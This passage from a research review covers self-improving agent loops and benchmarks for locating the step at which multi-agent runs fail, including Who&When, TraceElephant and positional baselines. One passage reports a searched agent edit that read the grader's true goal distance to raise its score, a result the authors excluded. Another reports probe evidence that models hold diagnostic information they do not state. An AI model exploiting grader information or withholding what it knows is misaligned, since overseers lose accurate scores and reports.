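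The loop relies more on measurement than on the forecasts to limit regressions. When it compares a new harness with the best one so far, it subtracts from the new harness's score twice the share of tasks that only the best one solved. For example, a new harness that scores five points higher but breaks 5% of the tasks loses the comparison.

### A hit rate of one in ten

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such forecasts came true in 18 runs of several self-improvement loops, including its own version of Agentic Harness Engineering. In each run, one Qwen model edited the harness of a second Qwen model that fixed bugs in Python projects. With every edit, the editing model named the failing tasks it expected to fix, but only one in ten of those tasks passed in the next round.

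This is much lower than the 33.7% precision Lin and colleagues found, but the models, tasks and scoring rules all differ. Wang and colleagues also don't give a chance baseline. If one in ten failing tasks would have passed on a second attempt anyway, the forecasts were no better than chance.

The results were noisy. When the researchers reran every validation task whose outcome had changed after an edit, half of the changes did not reproduce. Counting only the changes that did, the edits fixed 148 tasks and broke 134.

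*VERSE* lets the editing model run a draft edit on a few tasks before submitting it, and counts a task as fixed only if it passes twice. In 17 of 170 such trials, the draft fixed a failing task that it targeted. A trial is more reliable than a forecast, but it requires at least one full run of the agent.

### A forecaster that learns from earlier edits

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, try to make forecasts good enough to improve an edit before anyone tests it. They start from HyperAgents, a system in which a task agent and a meta agent form a single editable program. The task agent does the tasks, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own part. The system keeps every version in an archive and chooses one as the parent of the next.

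Xie and colleagues add a forecaster to this, which they call the Improvement Dynamics Model. It is a separate program that prompts a language model with fixed weights to predict what a proposed code change will do. The forecaster and the meta agent start out with the same underlying model, but the forecaster predicts the effects of the meta agent's edits, not its own, so this is a looser case of self-attribution than the contracts above.

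One generation goes as follows:

1. The meta agent proposes a change to the parent's code.
2. The forecaster reads the change, the parent's results and the history of earlier changes. For each coding task, it gives the probabilities of four outcomes: a patch that passes the tests, a patch that fails them, an unfinished run and a run that produces no patch.
3. The system averages the probabilities of success and corrects for the forecaster's usual bias. If the result is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the change.
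4. The forecaster predicts the effects of any revised change, and the system then tests the new agent, however bad the forecast.

Suppose the parent solved four of ten tasks. The forecaster predicts a 50% success rate for the new version, but its past predictions have been 15 points too high on average. The corrected forecast is 35%, which is below the parent's 40%, so the meta agent revises the change. The meta agent can also see what kind of failure to expect, which helps because a wrong patch and a missing patch need different repairs.

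Every five generations, the meta agent also uses the forecaster's past errors to rewrite it. The old version stays in use for the next five generations, and both versions then forecast the edits from that period without seeing the results. The new version takes over only if its forecasts for individual tasks are better and its forecasts of the overall score, after removing any constant bias, are no worse. An update that only fits old results will usually fail this test.

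The measure of a good forecast is Brier loss. For each possible outcome, one takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The loss is the sum over all outcomes, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a patch that fails the tests:

- When the task succeeds, the loss is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18.
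- When the patch fails the tests, the loss is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98.

### How much the forecasts help

The experiments cover coding, reviewing research papers, designing rewards for a simulated robot, and grading Olympiad mathematics. The system worked on paper review and robotics together. Each method had five runs of 40 generations in each setting.

The main measure is the area under the budget curve, which is the average, over the whole run, of the best score found so far. It is higher when a run finds good agents early. In coding, the median was 0.306 with the forecaster and 0.210 for HyperAgents. On 166 held-out coding tasks, the median gain over the initial agent was 13.25 percentage points (22 tasks) with the forecaster and 5.42 points (9 tasks) without it.

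However, the runs with the forecaster used more than three times as many tokens. When Xie and colleagues compared the two methods at the same token budget, the forecaster's advantage on the area measure fell from 46% to 10.9%. Its advantage on the combined paper-review and robotics score was only 3.9% even before this adjustment.

The forecaster also gives the meta agent a second look at its work, and that second look might help even without a forecast. The researchers tested this in coding with several variants. In the table, the areas for the three middle rows are derived from the differences the researchers report. The success rate is for all the new agents in a run, on the same ten tasks.

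| Method | Revision of drafts | Median area | Median success rate | Mean tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents | Never | 0.210 | 17.00% | 49 |
| Revision without forecasts | Always | 0.262 | 29.25% | 139 |
| Forecaster that never changes | When the forecast is low | 0.279 | 28.25% | 135 |
| Updated forecaster, constant revision | Always | 0.289 | 36.50% | 208 |
| Full method | When the forecast is low | 0.306 | 29.50% | 170 |

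More than half of the improvement over HyperAgents (0.052 of 0.096) appears when the meta agent simply reconsiders every draft. The full method's leads over the other three variants are small, and all three 95% intervals include zero. At equal token budgets, its lead over revision without forecasts shrinks to 0.012. Five runs per method are too few to show that updating the forecaster helps the agents.

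The best evidence that the forecasts help comes from comparing the two variants that always revise. Both give the meta agent the same instruction to reconsider, but only one adds a forecast. The new agents from that variant solved 36.5% of the ten tasks, compared with 29.25% for the other variant.

Some of this benefit may come from catching edits that break everything. In one coding run, the meta agent damaged a file, noticed, and ran out of tool calls before it could finish the repair. The forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of an unfinished run. This forecast triggered a revision that corrected the syntax, and the resulting agent solved 11 tasks. An ordinary syntax check would also have caught the error. Predicting which few tasks a working edit will break is much harder.

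Xie and colleagues tested whether a forecaster's experience transfers to a new domain. They took one forecaster that had evolved on paper review and robotics and used it in five runs on mathematical grading, with new task and meta agents. The median area was 3.4% higher than with a new forecaster, or 2.3% higher at equal token budgets. Median accuracy on 100 held-out tasks was four points higher. They tested only one evolved forecaster, so another might do better or worse. The tested forecaster's instructions included the advice to start from the parent's result on each task and adjust for the change, which is sensible in any domain.

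### Better forecasts are not necessarily accurate

The forecasts seem to improve. In coding, the updated forecaster had lower Brier loss than the version in use in 19 of 28 comparisons, all on edits made after the update. If updates made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the updated forecaster would win 19 or more about 4% of the time. The comparisons came from only five runs, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

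In a second comparison, the final forecasters had 8.7% to 24.4% lower loss than the initial ones on a fixed set of early edits. This test is less convincing because the meta agent uses records of past edits when it rewrites the forecaster, so it may already have seen the outcomes of these edits.

But a forecaster can improve a great deal and still be poor, and Xie and colleagues don't report a hit rate, a chance baseline or a separate score for regressions. They give absolute losses for only one update, in a coding run, where the loss fell from 0.617 to 0.595. Both versions beat a uniform guess, which would give each of the four outcomes a 25% chance and always have a loss of 0.75.

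A more demanding baseline would always forecast each outcome at its overall frequency. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed, 50% produce a patch that fails the tests, and 10% end in each of the other two ways. Always giving these four probabilities has an expected loss of 1 − (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.64, slightly worse than the updated forecaster. But if the other 70% of attempts all produce a patch that fails the tests, the baseline's loss is 0.42, much better than the forecaster's. The paper doesn't give the mix of outcomes for these edits, so it is unclear whether the forecaster beat this baseline, which doesn't use the code.

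An even better rule would use each task's own history, since some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. In one run, the meta agent added code to the forecaster to calculate how often each task has had each outcome. This should improve the forecasts, but it adds information only about the tasks, not about the edit.

One experiment isolated what the forecaster learns from the edit itself by comparing normal forecasts with forecasts made without seeing the code change, for 15 edits in paper review and robotics. Seeing the change reduced the loss by 16% in paper review and 20% in robotics. The forecaster therefore gets some information from the edit, but it is unclear whether this helps it foresee regressions. The parent's results and the forecasts for each task would be enough to calculate precision and recall for regressions, as Lin and colleagues did.

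### Which edit deserves the credit?

Agents can be wrong about why they succeeded as well as why they failed. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do scientific research, describes agents that had to choose a quantity to measure. Of the five agents with a free choice, three defended their choice with physically incorrect explanations. A self-improving agent makes the equivalent mistake when it credits a higher score to the wrong edit. An ablation, which tests the edits separately, can expose this mistake.

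Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the best check of this kind in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 with three search methods, ADAS, AFlow and KDLoop, to improve agents that act in simulated physical environments. After the search, they added each surviving edit by itself to the original agent and tested the edited agent three times on held-out tasks. The table gives the results for MapGPT, an agent that follows navigation instructions and originally succeeded 39.4% of the time.

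| Search method | Edit | Change when added alone (points) | Change with all the method's edits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDLoop | Tolerance to elevation noise, with new descriptions of headings | +5.7 | +5.6 |
| KDLoop | A condition on stopping | +0.3 | +5.6 |
| AFlow | Tolerance to elevation noise | +5.2 | +6.6 |
| AFlow | Decision rules | −0.2 | +6.6 |
| AFlow | History tags | −3.6 | +6.6 |

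Essentially the same edit accounted for most of the gain with each method. The other edits did little, and the history tags may have done harm. According to Zhou and colleagues, the searching agents did not distinguish the edit that mattered from the others. They often chose the next edit by the overall score, even though they had detailed logs that could have shown which mechanism mattered.

For SmartWay, another navigation agent, ADAS selected a combination of edits that scored 4 points higher than the original agent during the search but 9 points lower on held-out tasks. One of the edits, a vote among three samples, lowered the held-out score by 7 points by itself.

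In these ablations, AFlow's three separate changes add up to 1.4 points, but the complete set gained 6.6. The history tags may help once the elevation problem is fixed, or the difference may be noise, since repeated tests of the same agent varied by a few points. Removing one edit at a time from the finished agent would help distinguish these explanations.

The study also tests self-attribution only indirectly. The researchers inferred the agents' views from what the agents kept and tried next, and never asked them which edit had raised the score. A direct test would ask the agent to estimate each edit's contribution before the ablation, then compare the estimates with the results.

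Even a correct answer could be misleading. AFlow's best score on SmartWay came from an edit that gave the agent its true distance from the goal, taken from the software that grades the runs. An agent that credited this edit with the higher score could well be right, but the improvement would disappear wherever the grader's information was unavailable. Zhou and colleagues excluded the result for this reason.

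## Who&When: naming the step at which a run failed

To choose a useful edit, an agent usually has to find out what went wrong in a failed run. Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025) was the first benchmark of how well language models do this for systems of several cooperating agents. A language model acting as judge reads the log of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. GPT-4o, the main judge, found the right agent about half the time and the right step about one time in seven, using the procedure that worked best for each question. More recent models find the step in about half of the short logs and a third of the long ones.

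In Who&When and the benchmarks that followed it, the judge reads another system's log, so the scores bear only indirectly on self-attribution.

### How people labelled the failures

Who&When contains logs of 184 failed runs on questions that require web searches and other tools. The 126 short logs come from teams of agents that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for each question. The 58 long logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code.

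Three annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They first worked separately, then settled uncertain cases together and checked one another's labels. Each annotator was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. Zhang and colleagues don't report a standard measure of agreement, so it is hard to know how often a careful person would match the final label. The annotators decided by reading the logs and did not rerun the systems with the supposed mistake corrected.

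The logs record what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 184 logs and concluded that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from at least 21% of them.

### Three ways to question the judge

Zhang and colleagues tried three procedures:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
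- **Step by step:** the judge reads one more step at a time and says whether the decisive mistake has just occurred. The first "yes" is its answer.
- **Halving:** the judge says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step remains.

They ran each procedure with and without telling the judge the correct answer to the original question. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

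| Procedure | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once, answer unknown | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, answer unknown | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving, answer unknown | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| All at once, answer known | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
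| Step by step, answer known | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Halving, answer known | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

On short logs, all three procedures were worse than random guessing at finding the step when they weren't given the correct answer to the task. When they were given it, the step-by-step and halving procedures both did better than guessing. On the long logs, the best score was 8.8%, or about five of the 58 logs, compared with two or three for guessing.

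GPT-4o was best at naming the agent at fault when it read the whole log at once, and usually best at naming the step when it read the log one step at a time. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times, and a judge that picks any of its steps still gets the agent right. A judge that has read the whole log can also form a general impression of who performed badly without finding the mistake. In about half of the long logs, GPT-4o named the right agent but the wrong step.

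Reading step by step makes the judge compare each action with what came before it, which helps it notice a specific error. But it can't see whether the system later recovers, and one false alarm ends the search. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and the decisive mistake is at step 20, it has only a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of getting that far. Halving also fails after one wrong decision. Searching a 64-step log this way takes six decisions, so a judge that gets each one right 80% of the time finds the step in only 26% of cases (0.8⁶).

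Zhang and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two reasoning models of the time, and found neither accurate enough for practical use.

### Newer models on the same logs

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on part of the benchmark.

| Judge | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
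|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |

The percentages come from only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. The margin of error is about 12 points for a score of 50.8% on the short logs and about 18 points for a score of 35.7% on the long logs. The order of the models is therefore uncertain, but all five score well above chance.

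*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested another recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on almost the whole benchmark and got lower scores. Going through the logs step by step, the model found 32.0% of the decisive steps in short logs and 19.0% in long ones. The lower scores may come from the model, the prompts or the choice of logs.

The procedure also matters. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested ErrorProbe, which has one component analyse the failure and another verify the diagnosis. GPT-4o named the failing step in 38.6% of short logs and 21.8% of long ones with ErrorProbe, compared with 20.6% and 13.8% when it went through the log step by step. The 2025 scores were therefore below what even GPT-4o could achieve.

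### Records of what each agent saw

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, to fill gaps in the Who&When logs. It records everything the agent received at each step as well as what it wrote, and includes the software needed to rerun each system. Most of the runs are from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One, but 44 are from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs.

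TraceElephant defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent approves it. Correcting the invented fact would have saved the run, so inventing it is the decisive step in Who&When. In TraceElephant, the decisive step is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. A judge that understands the run perfectly could therefore give an answer that only one of the benchmarks counts as correct.

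Annotators agreed fairly well. Before they discussed any cases, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The best judge that only read the records was an agent that could search them. When it knew the task's correct answer, it named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, these figures fell to about 54% and 17%. So missing information explains a substantial part of the difficulty, especially in finding the step.

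Letting the judge rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy only to 33.3%, with the judge naming the correct step in six more of the 220 runs. For the single coding agent, the judge named the correct step in 15 of 44 runs, up from 13.

Reading everything at once was more accurate than going step by step for naming both the agent (62.2% against 60.9%) and the step (28.1% against 16.7%), so the trade-off from Who&When did not reappear. The best way to question a judge seems to depend on the model and the records, so an agent that diagnoses failures can't simply adopt the procedure that worked best in 2025.

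### Failures with several reasonable explanations

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct label. If a team of agents starts on a question by writing code, one analyst may call this the mistake because the team should have searched the web first, while another may accept the plan and blame an error in the code.

The MP-Bench benchmark has 289 logs from the same two systems as Who&When. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, each of the others had about a 48% chance of marking it too.

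In and colleagues ask a judge to diagnose each failure three times and rank the steps by how often it identifies them as the cause. They compare this ranking with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to steps that more experts marked. On the automatically assembled teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. On the hand-built system, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking.

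They go too far in concluding that earlier judges did badly because of the benchmarks rather than because models lacked the ability. They used newer models, different logs and a more lenient score, and did not mark the same answers against single labels for comparison. Accuracy on Who&When has also risen sharply since 2025 with the labels unchanged, so weaker models must have been part of the problem. Some of the disagreement may also be error, since an expert can overlook a mistake or blame a harmless step. Still, the results suggest that a perfect score on single labels is out of reach, and that an answer marked wrong may be reasonable.

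### Injecting an error into a successful run

To avoid human labels, *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and introduces an error there. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains that an extra instruction in the agent's prompt produces the error, after which the run resumes. If the run now fails, it enters the benchmark with the altered step as its label. This method produced 12,326 failed runs involving text, images and video.

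The labels fit the counterfactual definition well because the original run shows that the task can succeed with a different action at that step. Some of the runs might have failed by chance anyway, and placebo reruns with the original action would show how many.

Jin and colleagues tested three recent judges on 1,251 of the text runs, where random guessing finds the right step 25.7% of the time.

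| Judge | All at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.3% | 63.6% |

Two of the judges were no better than chance when they read the whole log at once, but all three found more than 60% of the errors when they read it step by step. One likely reason is that everything before the injected error comes from a successful run, so the first thing that looks wrong is usually the error. A natural failure may contain several harmless mistakes before the decisive one.

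Xu and Gao studied 311 runs of an agent that plays a text-based household game. Each run has 30 steps, one of which contains an injected error, so random guessing finds it about 3% of the time. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. The newest of these models did no better than the older ones, even though the wording of a single step is often enough to identify the error.

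Injected errors may also differ from the mistakes agents make on their own. Xu and Gao compared the two in AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 injected and 55 natural failures. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro found 63.9% and 54.5%. For these two judges, scores on injected errors are not badly misleading, although the samples are small and the tasks differ.

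### Reading the answer from a model's activations

A judge that names the wrong step may have failed to recognise the mistake, or it may have processed the relevant information without using it in its answer. Zheng and colleagues investigated this with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If a simple probe can predict something from the activations, they must contain information about it, whatever the model writes.

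Zheng and colleagues ran each Who&When log through a frozen model and recorded the activations at the end of every step. Their probe scores each step with a weighted sum of its activations, using weights learned from labeled logs. On a new log, it selects the step with the highest score.

With Qwen 7B, a small open model, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs. When Zheng and colleagues prompted the same model in three ways, it found the right step in 11.1%, 12.7% and 14.3% of them. On the long logs, the probe scored 28.6% and the best prompt 7.1%. For all seven small models in the study, the probe found the right step more often than every prompt did.

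Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled Who&When logs and the prompted model was given none. Activations also carry information about which agent is acting and how far the run has progressed. If the annotators blamed some agents or positions more often, the probe could learn this pattern without detecting any mistakes. A control probe given only the agent's name and the step's position would show how much of the 47.6% comes from such patterns.

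In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues identified the parts of the model whose attention most often fell on the faulty step, and used them to steer the model towards naming that step. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short logs to 30.2%, about twice that of the best prompt. The information can therefore influence what the model writes. But the researchers again needed labels to choose these parts, so this experiment doesn't rule out learned patterns either.

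Two other methods rely less on labels from Who&When:

- Jin and colleagues trained a larger classifier on the activations of Qwen3.5-27B, using about 2,500 runs from a separate collection. It found 45.4% of the steps in the short Who&When logs and 33.3% in the long ones. The same model scored at most 32.3% and 17.2% with the two prompts they tried.
- Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues looked for steps whose activations differ from the usual patterns in failed runs, and used labels only to choose settings. With Qwen3.5-9B, their method scored 47.6% and 34.5%.

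These results make it likely that small models process useful information about the faulty step that they don't express when asked directly. Better prompting can recover much of it. ErrorProbe raised Qwen3.5-9B to 39.7% on the short logs, whereas the simpler prompts reached at most 17.5%. Outside researchers can't read the strongest models' activations, so it is unclear whether those models have a similar gap. When asked directly, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra match or exceed the probes on the small models.

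### When an agent reads its own log

The main judge in the original Who&When experiment was GPT-4o. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) reports that the hand-built system also ran on GPT-4o, so the judge was diagnosing runs by the same model in both groups of logs. This makes the experiment closer to self-diagnosis than it first appears, although the judge worked in a new session and wasn't told whose runs they were.

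An agent that explains a failure in the same session may still have every instruction and tool result in its context, and the TraceElephant results show how much these inputs help. It may also have its earlier reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from the household-game logs, the three judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points. That drop probably overstates how much reasoning helps in ordinary failures, because the instruction that caused the error also shaped the reasoning at that step.

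These advantages come from a better record, so an outside judge with the same record would have them too. Only the agent's own model has the activations from the original run, and the probing results suggest that a model's answers don't reliably reflect such information.

The same context can also mislead the agent. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe a run in which an early wrong click, at step 12, took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent many steps trying to recover. These later steps look worse than the click that made them necessary, so a judge may blame one of them. An agent still working from the wrong page may be especially prone to this mistake, because it has treated the click as correct ever since.

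An agent diagnosing its own failed run may also lack the correct answer. In TraceElephant, withholding the answer lowered the best reading judge's step accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%. A coding agent with access to failing tests would have some of this information, but an agent that only learns that its answer was wrong would not.

Finally, an agent may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it. In and colleagues found that repeated diagnoses by one model disagreed much less than diagnoses by different models. Combining different models also gave better rankings. On the hand-built system, the best single model scored 0.44 with three attempts, while GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 together scored 0.50 with one attempt each. An agent that asks its own model for a second opinion is therefore likely to learn less than one that asks a different model.

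## How well rules that ignore the content of a run do

A rule that always names the last step of a run can do better than a language model at finding the step labelled as the cause of failure. Naagarajan and Streif tried this on SILENT-Bench, their collection of failed runs by customer-service agents. On three of its five parts, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any other method they tested. The scores are high largely because of how the researchers placed the labels.

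### Why the last step is usually right

The agents handle airline bookings or retail orders for a simulated customer. Some failures contain a harmful action, a step that makes the goal unreachable, and the label goes on that step. Most failures are omissions, and by convention the label then goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is either the hand-off to a human or the agent's last tool use.

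In one omission, the agent thinks about the request, looks up the customer's details, thinks again and transfers the customer to a human without changing the reservation. The transfer is the fourth and last step, so the last-step rule is right. Fourteen of the 34 failed airline runs by the smaller Llama model have only one step, so any rule gets those right.

The table compares three approaches. The "best positional rule" is whichever rule does best out of always naming the first, the middle or the last step. The other methods, which had no information about how omissions are labelled, include a GPT-4o judge and a program that picks the step with the most unusual activations.

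| Agent and tasks | Failed runs | Uniform guess | Best positional rule | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | 31% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 50% | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 14% | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 27 | 11% | 40% | 44% |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | 11% | 11% | 32% |

Naagarajan and Streif attribute Qwen's low positional score to its larger number of harmful actions, which caused 15 of its 47 failures. Harmful actions can't fully explain the score, because the other 32 failures are omissions and the last-step rule is right in only about seven runs. At least 25 omissions must therefore be labeled at an earlier step, probably because Qwen kept talking to the customer after its last tool call. The rule works only if the agent gives up and the run ends there.

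The judges' low scores also depend partly on how the labels define the step at fault. In the 32 longer failures by the 70B Llama, GPT-4o blamed one of the first two steps 18 times and the labelled step only six times. GPT-4o seems to have looked for an early mistake that led the agent to give up, which may be more useful to a developer than the step where it gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, how they label omissions, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B model's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B model's. The last-step rule still scored higher on both sets of runs.

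### Measuring the gain over a positional rule

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a method's gain over the best positional rule instead of its accuracy alone. The calculation needs only the length of each run, the labels and the method's answers:

1. Score the first-step, middle-step and last-step rules on the failed runs, along with a uniform guess.
2. Split the runs at random into two halves. Find which of the three rules does best on one half, then calculate its accuracy on the other. Repeat this many times and take the average.
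3. Subtract that average from the method's accuracy.
4. Test whether the gain could be luck, using a stricter threshold when comparing many methods or benchmarks.

Without the second step, luck would inflate the best rule's score, though in this study only by about one percentage point on average.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 failed runs of ten steps each, and the labelled step is the last one in 76 of them. In one random split, the rule of always picking the last step is right in 39 of the first 50 runs, so we choose it, and it is right in 37 of the other 50. Over many splits, it averages 76%. A judge with 70% accuracy is 60 points better than a uniform guess, which scores 10%, but six points worse than the rule.

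Now suppose another 100 runs have 20 steps each, with 4 labels on the first step, 8 on the middle step and 5 on the last. The best positional rule scores about 8%, so a judge with 30% accuracy beats it by about 22 points. To check whether that gap could be luck, we can look at the runs where only one of them is right. If both are right in three runs, the judge alone is right in 27 and the rule alone in 5. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 9,000 times.

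A judge with a negative gain may still have gotten useful information from the runs. Xu and Gao tested GPT-4.1 on 168 failed runs of an agent that searches videos. The rule of always naming the last step was right 73% of the time, and GPT-4.1 was right 66% of the time. GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that the rule missed, but it scored lower overall because it missed 39 that the rule found.

### Failures with a verified cause

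Naagarajan and Streif also scored the positional rules on the 66 failures, out of 596 in their larger set, whose decisive step they could verify by replay.

On 38 verified failures, the best positional rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a uniform guess. Always naming the last step no longer helped, because the decisive step came on average 42% of the way through the run. The high score for guessing implies that many of these runs had only a few steps. The 95% interval for the positional rule is 29% to 60%, so there could still be a moderate positional pattern, but not one strong enough to give a score of 96%.

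The scarcity of verified steps may be specific to these agents and tasks. In a newer version of the customer-service benchmark, replay could verify a decisive step in 63% of GPT-4.1's retail failures and 87% of its telecom failures. With a Mistral agent on the older airline tasks, replay could not verify a decisive step in any of 30 failures.

### Which methods keep an advantage

Naagarajan and Streif made 30 comparisons between a method and a positional rule, using 14 sets of runs from five benchmarks. After they corrected for the number of tests, only six comparisons showed a significant gain over the rule. In all six, judges were looking for the first wrong step in a written mathematics solution. On grade-school problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B found the first wrong step 52% of the time, compared with 19% for the best positional rule.

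None of the methods they ran on agent trajectories kept its gain under this test. Methods can also do badly where positional rules are weak. In TRAIL, a benchmark of 143 long agent runs, the best positional rules score only 10% and 3% on its two parts, yet a GPT-4o judge never identified the exact step.

Some published systems do better on Who&When. Naagarajan and Streif couldn't rerun the trained models because their weights are not public, so they applied the correction to the reported scores of four systems:

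- RAFFLES has a judge propose a diagnosis and an evaluator check it, over several rounds.
- AgenTracer is a model trained to trace failures.
- CORRECT looks up patterns from earlier errors.
- CHIEF builds a graph of how the steps depend on one another.

The next table compares their accuracy at naming the step with that of several rules that ignore the content of the run. It also includes more recent results from Zheng and colleagues and from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues.

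| Rule or method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best of first, middle and last step | 14.2% | 10.4% |
| Best fixed step number | 26.0% | 13.4% |
| Longest step | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Best result in the original Who&When paper | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | – | 29.3% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| Five recent models (Zheng and colleagues) | 42.9–52.4% | 25.0–39.3% |
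| Activation-based method (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT clearly beat the first-, middle- and last-step rules on the short logs, and CHIEF and RAFFLES clearly beat them on the long logs. AgenTracer and CORRECT also lead on the long logs, but those leads could be due to chance. The best original result does not reliably beat the rules on either set.

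These gains are smaller when measured against stronger rules. On the short logs, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best method in the original paper. On the long logs, naming the longest step is right 19.5% of the time in the samples that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used. CHIEF and RAFFLES beat that by only eight to ten points on 58 logs, a difference that could be due to chance.

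The published scores may also depend on the model and setup. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran the released code for CORRECT and CHIEF with GPT-4o, CORRECT found at most 16% of the steps in the short logs and CHIEF at most 15% in the long ones. With those scores, neither would beat the best simple rule.

Recent models have a more secure lead over the simple rules. All five that Zheng and colleagues tested beat every one by at least 16 points on the short logs. Their leads on the long logs are less certain because there are only 28 such logs, and the lowest score is just seven correct answers.

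The table's 12.0% for a uniform guess on short logs is lower than the 19.1% that Zhang and colleagues reported with the original benchmark. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues independently calculated 12.1% on samples of the same logs, so the lower figure is probably right. In that case, GPT-4o's original scores of 13.5% to 16.6%, when it wasn't given the correct answer, were slightly above random guessing rather than below it, but still well below the second-step rule.

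### Injected errors that reveal the label

Clues other than position can also replace an understanding of the run. Xu and Gao looked for such clues in Who&When Pro, the benchmark of injected errors. In the 311 household-game runs, the steps after the injected error contain no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the injected error in 310 runs. A program can find that step by checking which fields are empty.

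The wording also reveals the error. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without comparing steps. The classifier found all 311 errors in the household game. In another system, smolagents, it found 95% of the errors in 3,276 runs from the reasoning text alone.

The positional correction would not reveal this problem. A rule that names the last or second-to-last step finds only two of the 311 household-game errors, so the classifier gains about 99 points over that rule. Yet the classifier can't check a statement against what happened earlier. In one run, the agent has to put a book on a sofa and decides that "the book has been accounted for" when it has not found one. Recognising this as false requires reading the earlier steps, but the classifier finds the error without them. Xu and Gao could not determine whether such text makes the mistake obvious or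 carries traces of the injection.

One experiment tested whether judges rely on the point where the reasoning stops. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote plausible reasoning for the empty steps after the error, leaving the error unchanged. The experiment compared ordinary judges with models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, each of which was trained twice.

| Judge | Original runs | With reasoning added after the error |
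|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
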